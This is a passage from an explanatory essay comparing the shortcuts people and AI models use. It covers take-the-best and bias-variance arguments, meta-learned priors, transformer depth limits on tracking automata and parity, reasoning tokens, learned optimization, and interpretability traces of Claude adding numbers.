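| 25 | 0.983 | −0.267 | 0.858 |

If each sample costs 0.05, an agent should take only one, because two more would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.084 but cost 0.10. If each sample costs 0.005, an agent should take fifteen. An observer who didn't know these costs might call the first agent hasty and the second careful, although both are taking the best number of samples for their costs.

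Now suppose that the samples run in parallel and the only penalty is for waiting. A hundred samples take no longer than one, so the agent should take as many as its hardware allows. If we subtract 0.05 for one round of waiting, 101 samples give a chance of a correct answer above 0.999 and a net value of almost 0.95. This result assumes that the samples are independent. Copies of the same model may all have learned the same mistake, and a vote among them would then repeat it.

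Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, did a similar calculation for people. They noticed that people often respond as though they had drawn only one or a few samples from their beliefs, and asked whether this could be sensible when time spent sampling could go to the next decision. For a choice between two options, where a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, a single sample was best whenever acting took less than ten times as long as drawing a sample.

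When mistakes have no penalty, the best policy can be not to think. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, takes one second to act, and earns $1 for each correct choice. Random guessing, which is right half the time, earns $50 on average. Drawing one sample before each choice, at a second per sample, leaves time for only 50 choices, which earn $50 only if all of them are right.

Vul and colleagues' samples are also less useful than those in the table, because they come from what the person already believes. Suppose those beliefs correctly give one of two options a 70 per cent chance of being right. Deciding from a single sample is then correct 58 per cent of the time, and unlimited samples raise this only to 70 per cent. In the table, more samples can bring the agent arbitrarily close to certainty. So "one and done" can be good policy for people partly because samples take time, and partly because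 extra samples add no new evidence. A machine that can draw its samples in parallel saves the time but still gains no new evidence.

### Six predictions

The differences in cost suggest six predictions about AI systems. These are inferences from the framework and give only the direction in which behaviour should differ, so they are weaker than calculated predictions, such as the best number of steps away from an anchor.

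1. **Cheap memory should mean that models discard less information.** In the gambling experiment, take-the-best saved people from dealing with 24 payoffs by looking at only six of them. A model with all 24 in its context window saves little by ignoring the other 18. The same tendency could make models more sensitive than people to details that don't matter.

2. **Cheap parallel computation should mean that models weigh many cues at once.** A person who considers cues one by one can stop as soon as one of them settles the question. A neural network can combine a great many numbers in a single layer, so stopping early saves it no time. Its snap judgments should therefore depend on a weighted mixture of cues. If they usually turned out to depend on one cue while other informative ones were available, that would count against the prediction.

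3. **Scarce serial steps should push models towards lookup and parallel shortcuts.** Some calculations need more consecutive steps than the model has layers. In a single forward pass, the model then has to recall a stored answer, use a parallel shortcut if one exists (mathematicians have proofs about when it can) or settle for an approximation. Reasoning tokens should weaken this tendency.

4. **Learning that many copies share should favour stored answers over fresh reasoning.** Suppose that working out an answer costs 1 unit each time, while learning it so well that recall is practically free costs a million units. Someone who will need the answer a thousand times should work it out each time. If copies of a model will need it a billion times between them, training should store it. People do something similar with multiplication tables, but only for facts they expect to use often.

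5. **Where nobody charges for thinking, models should not economise on it.** If training rewards only correct answers, a model has no reason to stop while more reasoning has any chance of helping, and no reason to keep easy answers short. Once training puts a price on tokens, the model should write less, and it should cut most where extra reasoning helps least.

6. **Where data are scarce or noisy, models' rules should converge with human ones.** Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that simple decision heuristics need only a few examples to make substantial progress in learning, which is an advantage for a learner of any kind. Here the reason for using a simple rule lies in the environment, so cheap hardware shouldn't remove it.

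These predictions are harder to test in language models because the models learn from text written by people, who forget things, consider one point at a time and stop when they are tired. A model could pick up a human shortcut from that text even if the shortcut didn't reduce the model's own costs. A human-like shortcut therefore doesn't show that the model has human-like costs. A shortcut that suits the model's own costs and that people don't use would be better evidence for the framework.

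### Stored heuristics and learned search

The fourth prediction, about stored answers, needs a qualification because training can also produce a program that searches through possible actions and evaluates them against a goal each time it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a program a mesa-optimizer and asks what would make training produce one instead of a collection of stored heuristics.

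Stored heuristics have the advantage over search when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, because the model can then learn during training most of what it would otherwise have to compute at run time. A penalty on running time also favors them. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, need no search because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

Other conditions favour search. In a varied environment, a program that searches can work out what to do in situations that never came up in training. Search can also be a compact way of storing complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a large maze is long, while a general method for solving mazes is short. A training process biased towards simple programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. A program that can save intermediate results also has more time to search.

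Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of variety with a small model. Suppose the environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can supply a total of $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of possible behaviours. The finished program can add $x$ bits of its own by searching in whichever situation it faces, but building that ability uses up $f(x)$ bits of the training. Whatever is left has to be shared among all the situations. The best amount of search is

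$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As an invented example, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 10 situations, the best value of $x$ is 5, and search supplies 5 of the 1,002.5 bits available in each situation, or about 0.5 per cent. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and search supplies 50 of the 125 bits, or 40 per cent.

The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which makes stored heuristics seem less useful than they are. Real situations overlap a great deal. A rule learned from one chess position is often useful in thousands of others, so an environment may contain far fewer separate situations than it seems to. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy and say that many of its simplifications are questionable.

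Language models undergo an enormous amount of training, many copies share what is learned, and each forward pass is short, all of which favours stored heuristics. But the huge variety of user requests favours search, as do reasoning tokens, which let the model save intermediate results. A reasonable guess is that models rely mostly on stored heuristics within a single forward pass, and that any search takes place mainly in the reasoning tokens.

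Chess suggests the division won't be that clean. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without a separate search program would plausibly have to learn something like search internally. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network that looks ahead, but its learned preferences among moves override the result. Search and heuristics can also be hard to separate in people. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a grandmaster with one second per move, who probably has no time for a proper search and relies on heuristics. Years of play, much of it involving slower search, shaped those heuristics.

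## When the environment, not the hardware, favours a simple rule

A simple rule can predict more accurately than a complicated one, so an agent can have reason to use one even when computing power is plentiful. This is the best argument for expecting people and AI systems to end up with similar shortcuts.

The argument comes from research on ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and its environment. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each for a particular kind of problem.

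### Deciding on one good reason

The best-known tool in the box is take-the-best, which people used in a modified form in the gambling experiment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, presented it as a way to guess which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It works as follows:

1. If only one of the cities is familiar, choose that one. If neither is, guess.
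2. If both are familiar, recall the most reliable cue, which here is whether a city is the national capital.
3. If the cue favours one city, choose that city and ignore everything else.
4. If it doesn't, try the next most reliable cue. If no cues are left, guess.

A cue's reliability, or validity, is the proportion of correct answers it gives in the pairs where it favours one city:

$$v = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{wrong answers}}$$

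If only one of two German cities has a football team in the top league, that city is the larger one 87 per cent of the time. The national capital is always the larger city, but this cue only helps in pairs that include Berlin.

Once take-the-best finds a cue that favours one option, no combination of weaker cues can reverse the decision. Suppose one city was once an exposition site (a cue with 91 per cent validity), while another has a football team, a stop on the intercity railway and a state government. Take-the-best picks the first city, whereas tallying, a heuristic that just counts the cues on each side, picks the second.

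Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge, and asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest methods that should do better. The five rivals ranged from tallying to multiple regression, which weights each cue to account for its overlap with the others. Take-the-best matched or outperformed all of them in both speed and accuracy. However, the rules could use statistics from the whole set of cities, so the study didn't test how well they predict for new cities.

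Gigerenzer's group later ran that test on 20 data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates and house prices. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report that take-the-best beat regression and tallying by at least two percentage points on the new cases. It looked up 2.4 cues on average, while the others looked up 7.7. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall that when they asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result beforehand, the audiences consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

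The recognition step shows that an agent sometimes has to be ignorant to benefit from its environment. Simulated people who recognised half of the cities and knew nothing else about them got 65 per cent of the pairs right. In about half of the pairs they recognised only one city, which was the larger one 80 per cent of the time, and in the rest they guessed. Someone who recognised every city but knew nothing else would get 50 per cent by guessing. A language model that has read about all 83 cities can't use recognition in this way, but it might be able to use how often each name appeared in its training text.

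### Why ignoring information can help

The usual defence of heuristics is that they give up some accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that there is often no such trade. They say that beyond some point more information or more processing makes predictions worse, even when "information and computation are entirely free". They call this a less-is-more effect, and explain it with a standard result from statistics:

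$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias here means the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from, which is different from a "cognitive bias". Variance is how much those predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

A flexible method has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but high variance because it also fits accidents in the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with curves fitted to 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves followed those 30 days more closely, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on other days.

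The amount of data can change which rule has the lower expected error. Suppose that, ignoring noise, the expected error after *n* observations is 4 + 20/*n* for a simple rule and 100/*n* for a flexible one. The 4 is the simple rule's squared bias, which no amount of data removes.

| Observations | Simple rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.02 | 0.1 |

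The simple rule is better with fewer than 20 observations, and the flexible rule is better with more. If noisier data doubled both variances, the rules would tie at 40 observations. The calculation doesn't depend on the speed or price of the hardware.

Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring the relationships between cues, which are hard to estimate from a small sample. To check this, Gigerenzer and Brighton changed only the order in which the rule considers cues. Their version recalculates the value of the remaining cues after each one, to allow for overlap. On the city problem, this change lowered accuracy to the level of more complicated methods.

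But the same change helped in an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and their importance fell off steeply. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, each cue outweighs all the later ones together, so take-the-best always makes the same choice as a full weighted sum. Take-the-best had zero bias in this environment but still lost because its variance was higher. A heuristic that suits an environment's structure may therefore still learn poorly from a small sample of it.

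This reason for simplicity disappears when an AI system has thousands or millions of relevant observations, as it often does. But only observations that bear on the problem count, and a model trained on billions of documents may still have only a dozen cases of a new disease to learn from. Investment is a good example of the environment, not the hardware, favouring a simple rule, since investors have plenty of computing power. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison between 14 sophisticated methods, each with ten years of stock data to learn from, and the rule of dividing money equally among the options. None of the 14 consistently earned better returns than the simple rule.

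Other researchers tried neural networks on the city problem, and a small network at first seemed to overtake take-the-best when it trained on more than about 40 per cent of the cities. Brighton then repeated the comparison, testing each method only on cities it hadn't trained on, and take-the-best did better at every sample size. However, the network had at most 83 cities to learn from and began with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model facing a new problem has already learned a great deal that might help it interpret a small sample.

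### Using a cue less instead of ignoring it

Regression lost those contests because it fit small samples too closely. Take-the-best avoids this by discarding information, but a method could also keep the information and give it less weight. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love argued that the second approach is nearly always better.

Their first case behaves like the invented example. The task was to say which of two houses had sold for more, using ten cues such as living space and number of bedrooms. Take-the-best did better than regression after training on 20 pairs of houses, but worse after training on 100.

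Parpart and colleagues then showed that regression and the heuristics are opposite ends of a single scale. In Bayesian inference, a learner combines data with a prior, meaning what it believed before seeing the data. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior. A related method, ridge regression, has a prior that favours small weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w \rVert^2$$

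Here $X$ contains the cues for each training pair, $y$ records which item in the pair was higher, and $w$ is the list of weights. The first term penalises errors on the training data, and the second penalises large weights. When $\theta$ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As $\theta$ grows, the data have less influence.

Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the learner already knows which direction each cue points in. They proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the choice between two options, so the method becomes tallying. In a second model, the prior suppresses only information about how cues overlap. With an infinitely strong prior and a suitable decision rule, that model becomes take-the-best.

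So the heuristics are what a Bayesian learner would use if its priors about certain things were too strong for any evidence to change. Parpart and colleagues tested priors of many strengths on the same 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group used. They found that a prior of intermediate strength did best on every set, and they conclude that ignoring information is "rarely, if ever optimal".

The invented example shows why a compromise between the two rules can predict better than either one. With 20 observations, both rules have an expected error of 5. Averaging their predictions halves the simple rule's bias, so the squared bias falls from 4 to 1. The variance of the average is between 1.5 and 2.6, depending on how strongly the two rules' sampling errors are correlated (assuming the correlation isn't negative). The total error is between 2.5 and 3.6, well below that of either rule alone.

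The simulations also help to explain why regression lost some of the earlier contests. Small samples had led it to count a cue in favour of the wrong option. When it was given the direction of each cue, it beat tallying.

The heuristics can still be useful. The best strength for the prior depends on the environment. Parpart and colleagues could find it by comparing strengths on the test pairs, but a learner has to choose one beforehand. An agent with no good way to choose may do well to use take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether people use heuristics because the intermediate methods are too hard to compute, or use something like the intermediate methods and only appear to follow heuristics.

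For AI systems, the result narrows the sixth prediction, that models' rules should converge with human ones where data are scarce or noisy. A system with plenty of computing power has little reason to ignore a cue when it can give it a small weight. Its answers should often match those of a person who uses take-the-best, but its procedure may differ. An experimenter could test for this with cases where the best cue favours one option and all the remaining cues strongly favour the other. Take-the-best always chooses the first option in such cases, while a system that only reduces the weight of the weaker cues will sometimes choose the second.

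### Training a network on everyday problems

A learner could get a suitable prior by practising on many problems from its environment. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used this idea to ask how much of human learning the environment explains. They call their method ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

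Jagadish and colleagues needed thousands of realistic problems, so they asked Claude 2, a language model released in 2023, to write them. Claude 2 first named related quantities, such as calorie intake and body weight, and then generated plausible numbers for them. The researchers trained small neural networks on these problems. In each problem, a network saw examples one at a time and had to predict each new answer from the earlier examples. Training adjusted the networks after each batch, so they gradually learned how to learn from a few examples. The researchers then stopped adjusting the networks and gave them the problems that people had faced in 15 psychology experiments.

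The training penalised wrong predictions but not computation, and included no human choices. If the network behaved like people, its environment would be the obvious explanation. Jagadish and colleagues compared the network with established psychological models and with similar networks trained on artificial problems. In the table, "share" is the estimated proportion of participants whose choices a model explained best.

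| Task | Measure | ERMI | Closest rival reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a curve through data points | Error (lower is better) | 0.0171 | 0.0256 |
| Extending a curve beyond the data | Error (lower is better) | 0.0223 | 0.0424 |
| Sorting shapes into categories | Share (higher is better) | 43% | 41% |
| Sorting nonsense words into categories | Share (higher is better) | 32% | 24% |

ERMI also had the largest share in two experiments where people chose between options with several attributes, at 73 per cent with two attributes and 63 per cent with four. For shapes, ERMI practically tied with an older Bayesian model, although Jagadish and colleagues note that their comparison may have favoured the older model.

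ERMI matches people less well in the details of one well-known experiment, where people learn six kinds of rule for sorting shapes. The easiest rule depends on a single feature, such as colour, and the hardest requires memorising every shape. People's average error rates rose from 2 per cent on the easiest rule to 20 per cent on the hardest, with clear differences in between. ERMI's rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but were all 8 to 9 per cent on the four intermediate rules. Jagadish and colleagues say the order of difficulty is the same as people's, but their averages don't quite support this. Even so, ERMI was far closer to people than the network trained on artificial problems.

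The experiments on choice bear most directly on take-the-best. Earlier research found that people rely on one cue when they know the cues' order of importance, weight the cues equally when they know only which direction each one points, and use a weighted mixture when they know neither. Jagadish and colleagues trained a separate network on problems of each kind and measured how unevenly it weighted four cues, where 0 means equal weights. The scores were 0.34 for known order, 0.07 for known direction and 0.18 for neither, so the networks' weights were most uneven where people rely on one cue and least uneven where people weight cues equally. A network trained on artificial problems of each kind showed the same pattern, so the structure of the problems seems to matter more than who wrote them.

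Jagadish and colleagues interpret the score of 0.34 as one-reason decision making, but by their formula a network that used only one of the four cues would score 0.75, and one with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would score 0.38. The network evidently relied most on the best cue but still used the others, as one would expect from Parpart and colleagues' argument.

The environment probably doesn't explain everything about human learning. In *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the same sort of problems but limited its computational capacity. The network explained people's choices better than eight other models in two category-learning experiments. If limited computation helps explain how people sort shapes and words, we should not expect a model without that limit to learn in exactly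 the same way.

### Evidence about the world or about people

ERMI tests the environment's influence only if the problems Claude 2 generated resemble the world. They might instead resemble what people write about the world, and people's limits affect what they notice, remember and think worth explaining. About 75 per cent of the generated relationships between two quantities were straight lines, perhaps because straight lines are common in the world or perhaps because people find them easy to describe. Jagadish and colleagues say that human limits may already be present in the generated data.

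The network is unlikely to have become human-like just by copying the behaviour of Claude 2, the model that wrote its problems. The researchers asked Claude 2 for true values, not for the answers people would give. They also gave it one of the category experiments directly, and it didn't have difficulty with the same rules as people did.

Jagadish and colleagues (2025) also compared the generated problems with 28 real classification problems and found similar levels of difficulty and similar correlations between features. In both sets, a few features provided most of the predictive power, and a weighted sum of the features could mostly separate the categories. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* that generated category problems match the statistics of real ones.

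This check is useful but not independent of human interests. Researchers usually collect data on quantities they already suspect are related, and the comparison kept only the four most predictive features of each real problem. Claude 2 may also have produced the kind of problem that psychologists like to use, because the requester claimed to be a psychologist preparing a learning experiment and asked for answers that were predictable from the features.

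Training the same network on measurements gathered with as little human selection as possible, such as automatic sensor records, could separate the two explanations. If the network trained on Claude 2's problems still predicted people better, human habits in the text would be a likely reason. Networks trained only on arithmetic also avoid human text. Until someone makes such a comparison, priors drawn from text are reasonable evidence about the environment where measured data agree with them, and weak evidence elsewhere. The case for convergence therefore rests more on the contests over city populations and house prices, which used measured data, than on ERMI.

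## Proofs and small trained networks: what parallel hardware makes cheap

The third prediction is that a system with few serial steps will use lookup and parallel shortcuts. Small networks trained only on strings of symbols are a good test of this because they can't have copied their shortcuts from human text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, layered networks that use attention. A transformer is wide and shallow, because a longer input gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. A 16-layer transformer can't carry out 100 dependent steps at one step per layer.

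### Parity in three ways

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One way to find the parity of the eight bits 10110100 is to imagine a light switch that starts off. Each 1 flips the switch and each 0 leaves it alone. After each bit in turn, the switch is on, on, off, on, on, off, off, off, so the parity is 0. In this method, every step needs the result of the previous one.

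Another way is to work in pairs. The four pairs have parities 1, 0, 1 and 0. Pairing those results gives 1 and 1, and pairing again gives 0, for a total of three rounds.

The quickest way is to count all the ones at once, which gives 4, and take the remainder after dividing by 2. A transformer can do this in a single layer. Attention averages over all the positions, which determines the count if the length is known, and the next calculation determines whether the count is odd or even.

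| Method | Serial steps, 8 bits | Serial steps, 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a switch for each 1 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Combine in pairs | 3 | 10 |
| Count, then take the remainder | 1 layer | 1 layer |

All three methods are exact. A lookup table would also work for eight bits, with 256 entries, but for 100 bits it would need about 10<sup>30</sup>.

### Which processes have a parallel shortcut

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that parity is far from a special case. They studied finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them:

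$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$, $q_t$ is the state after that step, and $\delta$ is the rule. The light switch is an automaton with two states. A shortcut is a solution that gets every state right and whose depth (roughly, the number of layers) grows more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. Liu and colleagues were interested in shortcuts whose width also grows no faster than some fixed power of $T$, which excludes giant lookup tables.

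Their first theorem is that depth proportional to the logarithm of $T$ is always enough. A network can start on step 501 without knowing the state after step 500 by working out what steps 501 and 502 would together do to *every* possible state and storing the results in a small table. It can combine two such tables into a table for four steps, two of those into a table for eight, and so on. A thousand steps take about ten rounds of combining, and a million take about twenty. This requires extra width, because each table needs an entry for every state.

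Some automata need only constant depth, so the number of layers doesn't grow with $T$. Liu and colleagues proved this for every *solvable* automaton. Roughly, these are the automata that one can build from counters that cycle like a clock and memory cells that hold the last thing written to them. Shuffling three objects is an example. The order of the shuffles matters, but it is enough to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and keep a count that cycles through three values. Another example is a walker who moves left or right in a corridor and stops at the walls. Two layers are enough for this, however long the corridor is. The general construction is less practical, since its width can grow enormously with the number of states.

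Shuffling five objects is not solvable. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with constant depth and reasonable width can track it at every length, unless two classes of problem called TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> turn out to be the same. (The proof also assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision.) Both classes describe what circuits of simple logic gates can compute when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length:

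- TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that such circuits can solve at constant depth. A gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates report whether most of their inputs are 1. One forward pass of a transformer fits in this class.
- NC<sup>1</sup> contains the problems that they can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Tracking five shuffled objects is one of the hardest problems in this class.

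*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of the two classes as widely believed but unproven. Later, in November 2026, Anthropic published a proof that separates two algebraic relatives of P and NP. But according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, that proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes. So the limit on five objects still depends on a conjecture, though few theorists doubt it.

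### What small networks learn

A theorem of this kind proves that suitable weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) exist, but not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for them to memorise every possible one. For every automaton, including the unsolvable ones, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 per cent of new sequences right. More complicated automata needed deeper networks. Training was also unstable, and some runs got worse as they went on.

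These networks had too few layers to take one step at a time, so the result shows that ordinary training can find a shortcut when nothing else fits, but not that training favors shortcuts when a step-by-step solution would also fit.

The shortcuts were less accurate on unusual inputs. A network that finds parity by counting ones has to learn separately which counts are odd and which are even. Ones and zeros were equally common in the training data, so fewer than one in three million 100-bit sequences would have 75 or more ones, and a network could easily never see such a count. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues made ones more or less frequent, and fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, which suggests that a half-learned parallel shortcut can turn into shortcut learning.

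A recurrent network, an older type that reads one input at a time and carries a state forward, got all of these tests right. It also did better when the researchers hid many of the correct states during training. So the parallel shortcut saves serial time but needs more training data, covering more cases. Whether it is the better procedure depends on how scarce time is relative to training data.

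Liu and colleagues then let the transformer write down each state and read it back before working out the next one, and they biased its attention towards recent positions. With these changes, it learned the step-by-step procedure, which kept working on longer sequences and unusual counts. The framework predicts this result when serial steps become available. Training on the intermediate answers doesn't by itself explain the difference, because the first set of networks had also been trained to output the state after every input. But the bias towards recent positions also favours working step by step, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra serial steps alone.

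### The shortcut inside the network

High accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which shortcut a network has learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models to track three or five shuffled objects, then examined their internal workings. They gave a model a sequence of shuffles, changed the first one, and then restored some of the activations from the original run to see when the original answer came back. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current arrangement from each layer.

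Both methods gave evidence of pairwise combination. The length of sequence for which a layer had the right answer grew exponentially with depth, as one would expect if each layer joined neighbouring stretches. Some models used pairwise combination for the whole problem. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used pairwise combination for the rest. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation.

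They also found no sign of the constant-depth method for three objects, although it exists. This needn't count against the framework, because a network gains nothing by finishing in fewer layers. The variation between models is harder to explain. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up with different procedures, and models whose procedure began with parity generally did worse on long sequences. Training first on parity alone could push a model towards the parity method. The hardware was the same in each case, so the computing resources that each procedure needs can narrow down what a network might learn without determining which procedure it learns.

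### Reasoning tokens as serial steps

Writing down each state is a simple version of how a reasoning model uses reasoning tokens to gain serial steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer gains little if the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens). If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including those that a single pass can't simulate unless TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> coincide. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that with $T$ reasoning tokens, a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

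Extra tokens can help a transformer without adding serial steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers did better on some problems when they had a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result forward. They only give the network more positions to compute with in parallel, which helps on problems that can be split up.

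*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the accuracy of any trained transformer that works without reasoning tokens, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal showed what a suitable transformer could do with them. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a constant-depth circuit can reach. If someone replaces a model's reasoning with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as dots or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy can't stay above the ceiling, however it was trained.

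Their main test used 60 of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, a set called A<sub>5</sub>. For long sequences, the accuracy ceiling here is practically the same as guessing, or 1 in 60. This ceiling must also depend on the conjecture about TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>, because an unconditional proof of it would settle the conjecture. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved sequences of every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent.

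Networks that did not write out their steps could follow only a limited number of rearrangements, and the limit rose with depth. Two-layer networks tracked about 8, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. That is many more than one rearrangement per layer, so these networks must also have been combining steps in parallel.

### Tasks that need serial steps

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard for calling a task "inherently serial". They call a task parallel if a network of reasonable width can solve it with depth that grows very slowly with the size of the input, as in pairwise combination, and inherently serial otherwise. By this standard, tracking five objects is parallel.

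The clearest example of a serial task in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At each step, eight rules update every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The row can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut to its state after 1,000 steps would also give a shortcut for any program. Colliding billiard balls can imitate a computer too, which makes accurate physical prediction serial in the same sense. All this assumes that some problems with reasonably fast step-by-step solutions can't be parallelised, which is also unproven but widely believed. The paper also counts sequential decision problems and mathematical questions as serial.

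The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of each task. A solver could fill in many squares of an easy Sudoku at the same time, even if each square in a hard one depends on the others. An approximate answer may also be good enough and take far fewer steps. A model that is short of serial steps has reason to use a true heuristic here, since no exact shortcut is available.

The number of steps a task needs also depends on the basic operations available. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies transformers whose attention picks out one position at a time. To compute the parity of a string of bits, these transformers need roughly as many reasoning tokens as there are bits, while a transformer that can average over positions needs only one layer. A resource-rational analysis of a transformer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about parity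 depending on the kind of attention assumed.

Serial steps can help even when they aren't strictly necessary. A one-layer transformer can compute parity, but that solution is hard to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning parity with written intermediate steps, and a much weaker one without them.

### From proofs to large models

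Experiments by He and colleagues show that training can fail badly even when a solution exists. One of their tasks was solvable, so a constant-depth network could in principle get every answer right. Their four-layer networks got only a quarter right on sequences of 128, which is the score for working out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest. They also trained networks to write down only some of the running results, such as every second one. These networks did no better than chance. Lack of depth can't be the reason, because networks of similar depth had tracked about 30 rearrangements in a single pass.

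Theorems about what transformers can't do also say less about real models than they seem to, because they concern inputs that grow without limit while the depth stays fixed. In real models, input length and depth are both limited. Combining a million steps in pairs takes about 20 rounds, which could plausibly fit into a model with 80 layers. A large model could then track five shuffled objects across its whole context window in one forward pass, if it had learned how.

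Current evidence suggests that at least some large models haven't learned how. He and colleagues described the A<sub>5</sub> task in words to several open Qwen3 language models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. The models had to follow an object through a series of rotations, using a list of what each rotation did. With full reasoning, the largest model scored 62 per cent on four rotations and 29 per cent on eight. Without reasoning, no model scored above 3 per cent at any length, even on a version that needed only addition on a 60-hour clock. Such a model has more than enough layers for four additions, so it probably needs reasoning tokens here because of what it has learned, not because of a limit on what its layers could compute.

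## Shortcuts found inside large language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from text that people wrote, but pretraining rewards only correct predictions, so a model doesn't have to calculate the way people do. Researchers can find out how it calculates by tracing the steps inside a single forward pass. Sums suit this work well because they have definite answers, and researchers can compare the model's method with the familiar one taught in school.

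### Tracing a calculation

Much of a model's computation takes place in neurons, small units that each output one number. A neuron usually serves several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. This second network has 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. They then tested the resulting hypothesis about the original model by changing the corresponding activity in that model and observing its output.

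Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model evidently uses the state as an intermediate step, although they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the cases it describes are the successes. Even in those cases, the analysis captured only a small part of what the model did. A mechanism that passes an intervention test is probably real, but other mechanisms may contribute to the same behavior.

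### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once:

- **Size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the first path estimates the whole sum directly.

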